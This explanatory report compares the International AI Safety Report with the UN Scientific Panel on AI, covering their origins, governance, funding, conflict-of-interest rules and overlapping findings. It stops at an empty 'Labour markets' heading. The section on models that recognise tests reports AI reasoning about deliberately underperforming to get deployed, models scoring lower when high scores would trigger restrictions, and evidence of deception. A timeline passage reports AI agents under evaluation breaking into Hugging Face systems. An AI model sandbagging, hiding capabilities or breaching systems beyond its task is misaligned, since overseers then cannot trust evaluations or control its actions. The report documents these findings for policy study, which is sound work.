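# The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI: Overlap, Coordination and Rivalry

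## What are the two assessments, and why are there two?

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) both aim to tell governments what researchers know about artificial intelligence. The Safety Report began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK commissioned it and provides its secretariat. It has had an interim edition and two full ones, the latest in February 2026. The UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 experts, also in February 2026, for three years. The panel published a Preliminary Report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired every edition of the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

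### What a scientific assessment is for

Both groups write scientific assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research that experts write to inform governments. The experts do no new experiments. They work out which findings are solid and where specialists disagree, and they normally don't tell governments what to do. The second full edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes the panel's work as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

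A familiar precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its authors review published climate research, and government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line before publication. Negotiators can still argue about what to do, but they can hardly dispute a sentence that their own delegation approved. The groups behind the two AI assessments also want to give governments a common set of facts for negotiations, but neither has adopted line-by-line government approval.

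Few governments have staff who can test the most capable AI systems or keep up with the research on them. Those without such staff depend on what companies and better-equipped governments choose to tell them. The UN Panel emphasizes that all member states receive its assessments at the same time, regardless of their level of technological development.

AI adds a timing problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in ineffective measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its population exposed. The UN Panel made nearly the same argument five months later, in the press release for its Preliminary Report (2026). An assessment can reduce how much officials have to guess, though it cannot remove the dilemma.

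The two assessments belong to what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping international institutions that deal with one subject and have no agreed hierarchy. In AI, the complex also includes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which maintains principles for AI policy and tracks incidents; UNESCO, whose member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which works on technical standards; and a network of national AI safety institutes, whose members compare methods for testing models. Some of these institutions also take part in the assessments. The OECD and the UN both nominate people to the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts of the Safety Report, and ITU and UNESCO staff serve in the UN Panel's secretariat. No institution in the complex has the authority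 to decide which assessment governments should treat as the standard.

### The two histories on one timeline

| Date | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | Secretary-General convenes an advisory body on AI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; UK commissions the report | |
| May 2024 | Interim edition, for the Seoul summit | |
| September 2024 | | Advisory body's final report; Global Digital Compact |
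| 29 January 2025 | First full edition, for the Paris summit | |
| 19 March 2025 | | First draft of the founding resolution |
| 26 August 2025 | | General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Open call for candidates under way |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | |
| February 2026 | Second full edition (3 February), for the India summit | General Assembly appoints 40 members |
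| 3 March 2026 | | First meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | | Preliminary Report |
| 21 September 2026 | | First thematic brief |

In late October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, to examine international cooperation on governing AI. The Bletchley summit opened about a week later. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to build a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver a report and put the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

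From then on, the Safety Report's publication was timed to the AI summits. The interim edition was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, as Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, noted in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. That edition covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and was organised around what such systems can do, what risks they bring and what techniques exist to reduce those risks.

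Meanwhile, the UN's advisory body finished its work in September 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed a scientific panel and a global forum on AI governance, among other things. Days later, the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating the panel. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the rules and circulated a first draft on 19 March 2025. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus in August. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states where the UN Panel presents its annual report.

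While the UN was recruiting members, Bengio and the Safety Report's two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep policymakers current. To address this, they introduced the Key Update, a short publication between full editions. The first Key Update (2025), which the Australian government republished as a participating country, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second (2025) followed six weeks later and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

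The Safety Report's second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, and the press release on PR Newswire (2026) presented it as an input to the summit India hosted later that month. The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members the same month, from a list the Secretary-General had recommended. An open call the previous autumn had drawn more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

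The new members then had just over four months before the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. This largely explains why their first publication is a "preliminary" one. The Safety Report also started with an interim edition, published about six months after Bletchley because a summit was coming. The UN Panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains, including the science of AI, economic implications, human rights and child safety. The central warning on the page is that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities.

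The UN Panel worked faster on its first thematic brief, a short publication on a single subject. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, as heads of government gathered in New York, the UN Panel released an "advance unedited" assessment of the breach. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control more capable agents, though they did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief came out within about three months of the breach, sooner than annual assessment usually allows, and brought the UN Panel close to the job that the Safety Report's team had created Key Updates to do.

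### Why the UN created a second assessment

The dates do not support reading the UN Panel as a response to the Safety Report or a verdict on it. The advisory body began work before the Bletchley summit opened, and only the interim edition of the Safety Report existed when member states committed themselves to a panel in September 2024. One full edition had been published by August 2025, when the General Assembly founded the panel. Governments knew by then that they were creating a second assessment, but they were also carrying out a decision they had made a year earlier.

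At that time, the Safety Report's future was not secure. The Bletchley governments had asked for a report, but no treaty or standing organisation supported it. Early in 2025 the UK government announced a temporary arrangement with the participating countries. It would keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and Bengio would remain chair for 2025. A year later Bengio and colleagues still listed a secretariat of staff from the UK institute and from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The UN Panel, by contrast, is a standing mechanism that must deliver a report each year, and its members can be replaced without anyone having to renew the project.

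Membership mattered more, at least in the UN's own reasoning. The Safety Report grew out of an invitation-only summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The countries extend beyond rich ones to include China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, and the United States is absent. But only three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and the 29 make up about 15% of the UN's 193 member states. The advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, had already examined seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The quality of the Safety Report was irrelevant to those 118, most of them in the global South, because they had no part in commissioning it and no representative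 to comment on the drafts.

The UN Panel gives every member state a role in appointing its members and receiving its work, but most states will have no national on it. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and represent no government. They can come from at most about a fifth of member states, which is not much more than the share that nominates advisers to the Safety Report. However, every state has a vote in the General Assembly, which appoints the members, and a place at the Global Dialogue, which receives the panel's work. That makes a real difference to a government that wants standing in the process, and a smaller one to a government that wants its own experts to help write the text.

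Subject matter is another reason there are two assessments. The governments at Bletchley had asked about risks at the frontier of AI. The General Assembly gave the UN Panel a broader mandate, covering the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in the non-military domain. That includes who benefits from AI and who has access to it, questions that matter a great deal to countries with little AI industry of their own. After the UN Panel had been formally established, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier, which they said was partly to complement the Panel.

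The UN Panel is less careful about its predecessor in its public FAQ, where it claims to be the first global scientific body devoted to AI and to fill a gap that no existing body addresses. It contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", without naming the Safety Report. "One-off" is a poor description of a series that had by then produced an interim edition, two full editions and two Key Updates. "Time-limited" is fairer, given the terms on which the UK was keeping the series going. The Panel is the "first global" body only if global means answerable to all states, because a large international group of experts had already been reviewing the same science for more than two years.

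### The position in December 2026

The UN Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 to inform the second Global Dialogue, which it expects to take place in New York in May. Its reports and briefs will also inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Panel may publish more thematic briefs at any time, since its members choose the subjects. Their three-year terms run until early 2029.

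The Safety Report's future is much less clear. As of early December 2026, there is no known public announcement of a third full edition, and so no named sponsor or summit for one. There is also no sign of a Key Update since the February edition. The series may still continue, because a commission can exist for months before anyone publicises it. A notice on the UK government's page for the 2025 edition directs readers to the report's own website for "updates and future reports", but gives no date.

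The obvious occasion for the next edition of the Safety Report would be the next summit in the series, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the announcement from the Swiss communications office, BAKOM, covers themes and venue. It does not mention the Safety Report, but little follows from this because it does not list any reports that delegates will receive. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. On the same schedule, work on an edition for Geneva would have needed to start around the middle of 2026, so either it is already under way without publicity or the team would have to produce the report faster than last time. An edition published for Geneva would reach governments within weeks of the UN Panel's first comprehensive report.

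## Who commissions, pays for and controls each assessment?

Whether the Safety Report gets a third full edition depends largely on the UK government, while the General Assembly decides the UN Panel's future. Although their sponsors differ, their rules about who controls the text are nearly the same on the most important point. In both bodies, the experts decide what the report contains and do not need government approval.

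| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning authority | UK government, as host of the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Legal basis | Summit agreement and a UK commission | Resolution 79/325 |
| Funders | UK government, through the secretariat; no known public budget | Existing UN resources, plus Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute, with Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates staff from several UN bodies |
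| How members are chosen | UK picked the chair; the chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | Open call; Secretary-General recommends 40 names; General Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes | Over 30 writers under the chair | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN University staff |
| Who reviews | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | The members; they may consult outside experts informally |
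| Last word | Chair and writing team | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Government approval | None | None |
| Permitted subjects | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI; the chair sets the scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain |
| Outputs | Full editions and Key Updates | Annual report and thematic briefs |

### What each body may write about

The Safety Report has little formal law behind it beyond the Bletchley agreement and the UK's commission. The Crown owns the published text and licenses it for anyone to reuse. The rules for producing it are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures from that February. The government says good practice at bodies such as the IPCC inspired the principles, but the drafters left out the IPCC's best-known step, approval by governments.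 They wrote the procedures for the first report only and called for a review before any later one. In July 2025, with the second full edition in preparation, the government updated its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which still summarised the same rules.

Under those rules, the chair has the final decision on the scope of each report. This let Bengio narrow the 2026 edition to emerging risks after consulting others, without a vote of the participating countries. The UN Panel's members have less freedom because states fixed their subject in advance in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. No government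 approves a report, and neither does the Assembly as a whole.

The resolution also keeps the UN Panel out of military matters, a limit that negotiators tightened over successive drafts. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the word "non-military" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact. In the third draft, the resolution itself was to "focus" on non-military AI. From the fourth draft onwards, the limit extended to the activities of the panel and the Global Dialogue. The limit is in the preamble rather than the numbered paragraphs, but the UN Panel treats it as part of its mandate.

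On a plain reading, the UN Panel's military exclusion rules out autonomous weapons and battlefield targeting. It is less clear whether it covers capabilities that armies and civilians share, such as finding flaws in software. The Panel has addressed some of these, since its Preliminary Report discusses criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. The Safety Report's procedures do not exclude military uses, so its chair could include them if he judged them in scope.

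The panel's terms of reference are set by a UN General Assembly resolution rather than a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them and the Assembly can revise them. In the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly reserved the right to decide during the coming review of the Global Digital Compact whether to continue the terms of reference. Governments that dislike the panel's work will therefore have a chance to change its mandate well before the first members finish serving.

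### What governments argued over

The first draft of the resolution would have split the UN Panel into two tiers, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to oversee everything the panel produced, and the General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to that work. By the second revision, the negotiators had replaced both committees with a single panel of 40.

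Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Oweke recalls that the bloc wanted a modest link to governments, through which states could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role for states in nominating experts. According to Oweke, the countries of the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

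This is one side's recollection. The successive drafts are consistent with it, but they do not record who asked for what. The second revision required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. The draft of 17 July 2025 dropped that phrase, and the final text restored it and added a limit of two members per nationality. If Oweke is right about what the developing countries wanted, they got some of it on nominations but did not get a governing body of states.

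Governments found it easier to agree on limiting the role of the large technology companies. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The fourth required disclosure and added a limit of two members from any one employer or institution. Some outside experts had wanted companies to have a more formal role. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended allowing up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group and creating separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, but the General Assembly created neither council.

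The negotiators could not agree on much of the UN Panel's internal procedure and, according to Oweke, settled for a vague resolution because it was politically convenient. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how experts make decisions, and how reports are prepared and approved. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves, with no guidance from governments.

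That freedom protects the panel from states, but it also leaves outsiders with few rules to hold the panel to. The Safety Report has a weaker legal basis than the panel, but its public rules for handling disputed passages are more detailed.

### Money and staff

The General Assembly gave the UN Panel a secretariat "within existing resources", meaning without a new budget, and invited governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The panel's Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund. The secretariat writes there that the panel, which answers to 193 states, could not have carried out its responsibilities without these contributions.

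The donors' names are public, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not published the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and help in kind. These researchers are at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They do not claim that donors have captured the panel. Four of its 40 members are nationals of the three donor states (two Germans, a Japanese and a Spaniard). That would be unremarkable on any panel of this size and is not evidence that the donors bought seats. But ruling out a connection would require knowing the conditions attached to the money.

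Even less is known about the finances of the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues list nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, but their contributor list and acknowledgements include no outside donors. The UK presumably pays for its own nine staff. No public figure is known for the cost of the whole project or for what the writers receive. The Safety Report is more vulnerable than the UN Panel to one government changing its mind, though the Panel has more donors to account for.

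The first draft of the UN resolution named the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO as sources of support for the panel. The final resolution instead mentions an inter-agency working group on AI. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the job to the Office, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations. The Office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, as coordinator. Its staff handle logistics, communications and fundraising. Nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, including ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office, also took part in the Preliminary Report.

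The UN Panel has tried to keep these officials from influencing its conclusions. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and they report to the panel on matters of substance. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Tucker and colleagues want the panel's work to be more clearly separated from the Office, because the Office has its own policy mandate.

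Under the 2024 procedures, British officials have a role closer to the text through the Safety Report's secretariat. The secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. It also collates comments from government nominees and coordinates the edits that follow. The chair can overrule it on all of this, but the people who organise comments on a draft can affect which ones get attention, and some of them work for a government with its own AI policy to defend. The UK government maintains that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the 2025 edition, which is accurate if it refers to who made the final decisions.

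### Choosing the experts

About 2,600 people answered the UN Panel's open call for 40 seats. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, disciplinary range, geography and gender, and could not choose UN employees. He recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States reached the limit of two members. The General Assembly's vote gave the list its authority, but the Assembly had no competing candidates to choose among because he had recommended exactly 40 people. Much of the power over the panel's composition therefore lay with the Secretary-General and the officials who helped him choose from the applicants.

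The Safety Report has no open call for contributors and no limit by nationality. The UK picked Bengio as chair, and he appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but most of them did not write it. The contributor list names the chair, 33 other writers and 24 senior advisers. The writers come mainly from universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, and none lists a large AI developer as an employer.

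Governments choose only their own nominees to the Expert Advisory Panel. Some are academics and others are close to government. The UK government's July 2025 list has a computing professor for Brazil and the Canadian government's Chief Science Advisor for Canada. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ciarán Seoighe, the deputy head of the funding agency Research Ireland, described his role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts. The nominees are also supposed to promote the findings at home. In the 2026 edition they gave "technical feedback only", so they could challenge the evidence for a claim but had no role in endorsing a policy.

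### A disputed sentence, from draft to print

Suppose a writer proposes the sentence "No company can yet show that its AI agents will reliably obey an order to stop," and a government with a large AI industry wants it removed.

At the Safety Report, outside specialists see the sentence first, in an early draft of the chapter. The writers then put it into a consolidated draft, which goes to the government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, so the firms the sentence describes may well ask for softer wording. The writing team adopts the comments it considers appropriate.

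If the government's nominee still objects, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that all the nominees can accept, and if they can't find any, the chair decides. The nominee gets a near-final version and can ask for a footnote or an appendix that records the objection. The government can therefore delay the sentence and perhaps improve it, but only the chair can remove it against everyone else's wishes. Bengio and colleagues describe a somewhat more collective arrangement for the 2026 edition, in which the writing team under the chair "jointly had full discretion" over the content. If the chair and the writers ever disagreed, the 2024 procedures would favour the chair.

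At the UN Panel, the members would draft the same sentence. They produced the Preliminary Report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The objecting government has no nominee in the process. It might approach a member from its own country. But all 40 members serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being its employees, and they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. A member may still share the government's view without being instructed to.

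The members then have to reach what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls "broad consensus". No member has to endorse every point, so a single objector should not be able to veto the sentence, but the panel has not published a threshold for how many could. Tucker and colleagues criticise this gap and complain that the Preliminary Report smooths over disagreements that 40 experts from many disciplines must have had. The panel also has no known counterpart to the Safety Report's footnote, so a member who loses the argument can rely only on the general disclaimer that not everyone agrees with everything. These rules are more likely to make the sentence vaguer than to remove it, since vague wording is the easiest way to keep the support of 40 people.

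The UN Panel's work also receives less outside review. Its account of how it wrote the Preliminary Report mentions no round of comments from external experts and describes wider consultation as a future step. That is understandable given how little time there was before the first Global Dialogue, but it means fewer people outside the group had a chance to catch a mistake in the sentence. Oweke adds that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

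Once the members have agreed, no UN official or member state has the right to change the text. Tucker and colleagues, writing a week after publication, found it unclear whether states filter the panel's reports as they do at the IPCC. The resolution and the panel's own statements give no sign that they do. A government that objects to a sentence can criticise it at the Global Dialogue or at one of the General Assembly's meetings with the co-chairs, such as the briefing chaired by the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock. By then it can only try to influence the next report. At the IPCC, the same government's delegates could have held up a sentence in the summary until they got wording they accepted.

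Governments have more power over both bodies before drafting begins and after publication than during drafting. The UK can withdraw the secretariat it provides for the Safety Report, and a participating country can ignore the result. The General Assembly can rewrite the UN Panel's mandate, choose different members in 2029 or underfund it. A government that dislikes one sentence would find it hard to use these powers, but the threat might still make experts more cautious, and no published rule can entirely prevent that.

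The drawback of keeping governments out is that a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that his or her government never agreed to it. Each report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of governments. Oweke points out that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. The IPCC accepts slow and sometimes bitter negotiations, in a cycle of six to seven years, in return for summaries that governments have adopted. Both AI bodies chose speed, and neither could easily publish every year if government delegates had to approve its summary.

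### Conflicts of interest

Because governments cannot veto the text, the independence of its writers matters a great deal. Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it does not bar a member with a conflict of interest from drafting. Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the panel, whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, which sell the products under assessment.

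Tucker and colleagues compare these arrangements with those of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency runs a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, declarations are confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel, they argue, should publish a full declaration for each member and set up a standing committee with rules on when a member must step aside. They would also have donors pay into a common pool, so that no government's money corresponds to a particular report. (The outlet that published their article, Tech Policy Press, discloses that it has received a grant from the Omidyar Network.)

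On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel released its brief on the breach by OpenAI's agents, the British news outlet Byline Times alleged actual conflicts of interest on the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is not an admission that anyone changed a finding. While the declarations remain unpublished, outsiders cannot check which members had a conflict or whether those members worked on the relevant passages.

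The Safety Report would do no better under most of these tests. The 2024 procedures call for transparency about contributors' interests but do not specify a declaration form, a review committee or any rule on stepping aside. The report lists each writer's affiliation but no financial interests. AI companies are not on the writing team, but as reviewers they see the draft before publication and can propose changes. The names of the reviewing companies are public, but readers cannot tell what changes they requested or which ones the writers accepted.

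## How much of the same ground do the two reports cover?

Every risk in the Safety Report's second full edition also appears in the UN Panel's Preliminary Report, although the UN Panel gives biological weapons only a few sentences. The UN Panel adds subjects that the Safety Report leaves out or mentions in passing, such as children's rights, farming and environmental damage. The Safety Report covers in much more detail how to test AI systems and limit the harm they do. Where the two overlap, they mostly agree on the facts, but the UN Panel often writes with more confidence than the evidence it cites supports.

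### Scope and structure

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | Preliminary Report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain |
| Latest evidence | November 2025 | About the end of May 2026 |
| Length | 220 pages | 58 pages |
| References | 1,451 | 386 |
| Structure | Three chapters: capabilities, risks, risk management | Eight general findings, seven domains, evidence gaps |
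| Parts of a typical section | Key information, updates, evidence gaps, mitigations, challenges for policymakers | Main takeaway, key points, case studies in boxes |

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these in 2026 to concentrate on the subjects that scientists understand least. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also writes mainly about general-purpose AI, but it includes systems built for a single task, such as reading breast scans. It promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that weighs the data without leaning towards optimism or pessimism.

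During the Safety Report's own review process, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to its Expert Advisory Panel, objected that the interim edition of 2024 was too negative. One nominee's objection does not show that other governments wanted a different scope, but the General Assembly later asked the UN Panel to assess opportunities as well as risks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep the focus on risk but acknowledge AI's benefits in healthcare, research and education. They argue that societies must manage the risks to realise those benefits in full.

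Both reports have between six and seven references a page, so the Safety Report's greater depth comes mostly from its length. The Safety Report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, which helps readers judge how much of the evidence comes from the firms under assessment. The UN Panel's list has no such mark, but the Panel offers its executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French.

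The UN Panel's seven domains correspond to the Safety Report's chapters as follows.

| UN Panel's domain | Where the Safety Report covers it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Science, advances and trajectories | Chapter 1, on capabilities now and by 2030 | Both; Safety Report deeper |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | A few paragraphs in Chapter 1 | Almost only the UN Panel |
| Economic implications | Labour markets | Both; UN Panel wider, with growth and market power |
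| Security, systems and environment | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control | Both on security, with the Safety Report deeper; only the UN Panel on environmental harm |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Manipulation; criminal uses of AI-generated content | Both on manipulation; mainly the UN Panel on rights and surveillance |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Human autonomy, including AI companions | Both on companions; mainly the UN Panel on languages and children |
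| Management, governance and reliability | Reliability; all of Chapter 3, on risk management | Both; Safety Report far deeper |

Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope partly to complement the UN Panel, but the Panel did not avoid the subjects they kept. Its mandate covers all non-military risks, so it would have had to choose to exclude those subjects. Both reports cover the five subjects below.

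### Capability growth

Both groups measure progress partly by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below a chosen level.

Bengio and colleagues write that the best agents of 2025 could complete tasks about 30 minutes long with an 80% success rate, or just over two hours long with a 50% rate. They write that task length had doubled roughly every seven months. The UN Panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months, and its chart shows a fall from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. If task length doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year (2 to the power 12/7) and 11-fold in two. If it doubles every 4.6 months, it grows about 6-fold in a year and 37-fold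 in two.

The forecasts differ accordingly. Bengio and colleagues write that if the seven-month trend held, agents would finish tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They add that an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs, and that the test tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination problems of real work. The UN Panel writes that if the trend continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It gives neither a date nor the success rate behind its figures, though the task length measured for the same agent can be 30 minutes or two hours depending on the success rate required.

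Newer evidence explains most of this difference, and later results supported the faster estimate. METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). By then, public models could complete some tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate.

Mathematics shows even more clearly how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which experts saw a 50% chance that models would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Five months later, the UN Panel reported a top score of 88% on the test's first three tiers. That is above the survey's 75% threshold, although the two sets of problems may not match exactly.

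The two reports also describe the future differently. The International AI Safety Report presents four plausible scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UN Panel's report sketches a single path, from better agents in the short term to self-improving ones in the long term. It gives no probabilities and includes no scenario in which progress stops.

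The two reports disagree about how much energy supply limits AI development. According to the UN Panel, a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data is hampering steady progress. The International AI Safety Report also expects data to become scarce, but it judges that energy will probably not prevent developers from using more computing power before 2030, because new power capacity is under construction in the United States. The UN Panel's evidence about electricity supply is weaker, since it comes from a foresight exercise based on 21 sessions and 32 interviews with AI researchers.

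The two reports sometimes draw different conclusions from the same experiment. On a test of AI research engineering, agents outperformed human researchers when both had two hours, but did worse when both had eight. The International AI Safety Report treats this as part of a mixed picture, because real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback. The UN Panel calls such results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models have improved since the tests. Both points are reasonable. The reports agree on the result itself, but that agreement counts for less because both take it from the same study.

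### Models that recognise tests

Both groups report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers learn little from the test about how it will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model generated during evaluations. One passage raises the possibility that the task is a test, and that the model should deliberately do badly so that the company deploys it. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions.

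The UN Panel covers the same problem in a few sentences under the name "evaluation awareness". It concludes that a model could hide dangerous capabilities whether or not a person instructed it to. Neither group estimates how often models recognise tests or act differently when they do.

The two reports disagree more about deception. The UN Panel writes that deception is "increasingly observed in practice" and cites a 2024 survey as support. The International AI Safety Report describes relatively simple examples from laboratories and warns that the behaviour may not carry over to real use. A 2024 survey cannot show that a trend continued into 2026. The UN Panel may be right, but its stronger wording rests more on judgement than on newer evidence.

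### Biological misuse

The Safety Report devotes seven pages to biological and chemical weapons. It cites a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also discusses specialised AI tools for biology. In one study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard.

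Someone who can answer laboratory questions may still be unable to make a weapon, so researchers run "uplift" studies, which compare people who use an AI model with people who have only the internet. Researchers cannot legally ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the volunteers do harmless tasks that need similar skills. Earlier studies found little or no uplift, but many were small and soon out of date. A more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections, and OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size of the risk remains substantially uncertain.

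The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists biological misuse among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. But in the same passage it says that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", without citing any. Bengio and colleagues, who review the studies in detail, are less firm about the direction of the risk.

The UN Panel's mandate only partly explains why its report covers biological and chemical misuse so briefly. The panel excludes such misuse where it concerns the military domain, but misuse by criminals and terrorist groups remains within its scope. The panel may have lacked the time to cover this properly or given other subjects priority.

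### Labour markets

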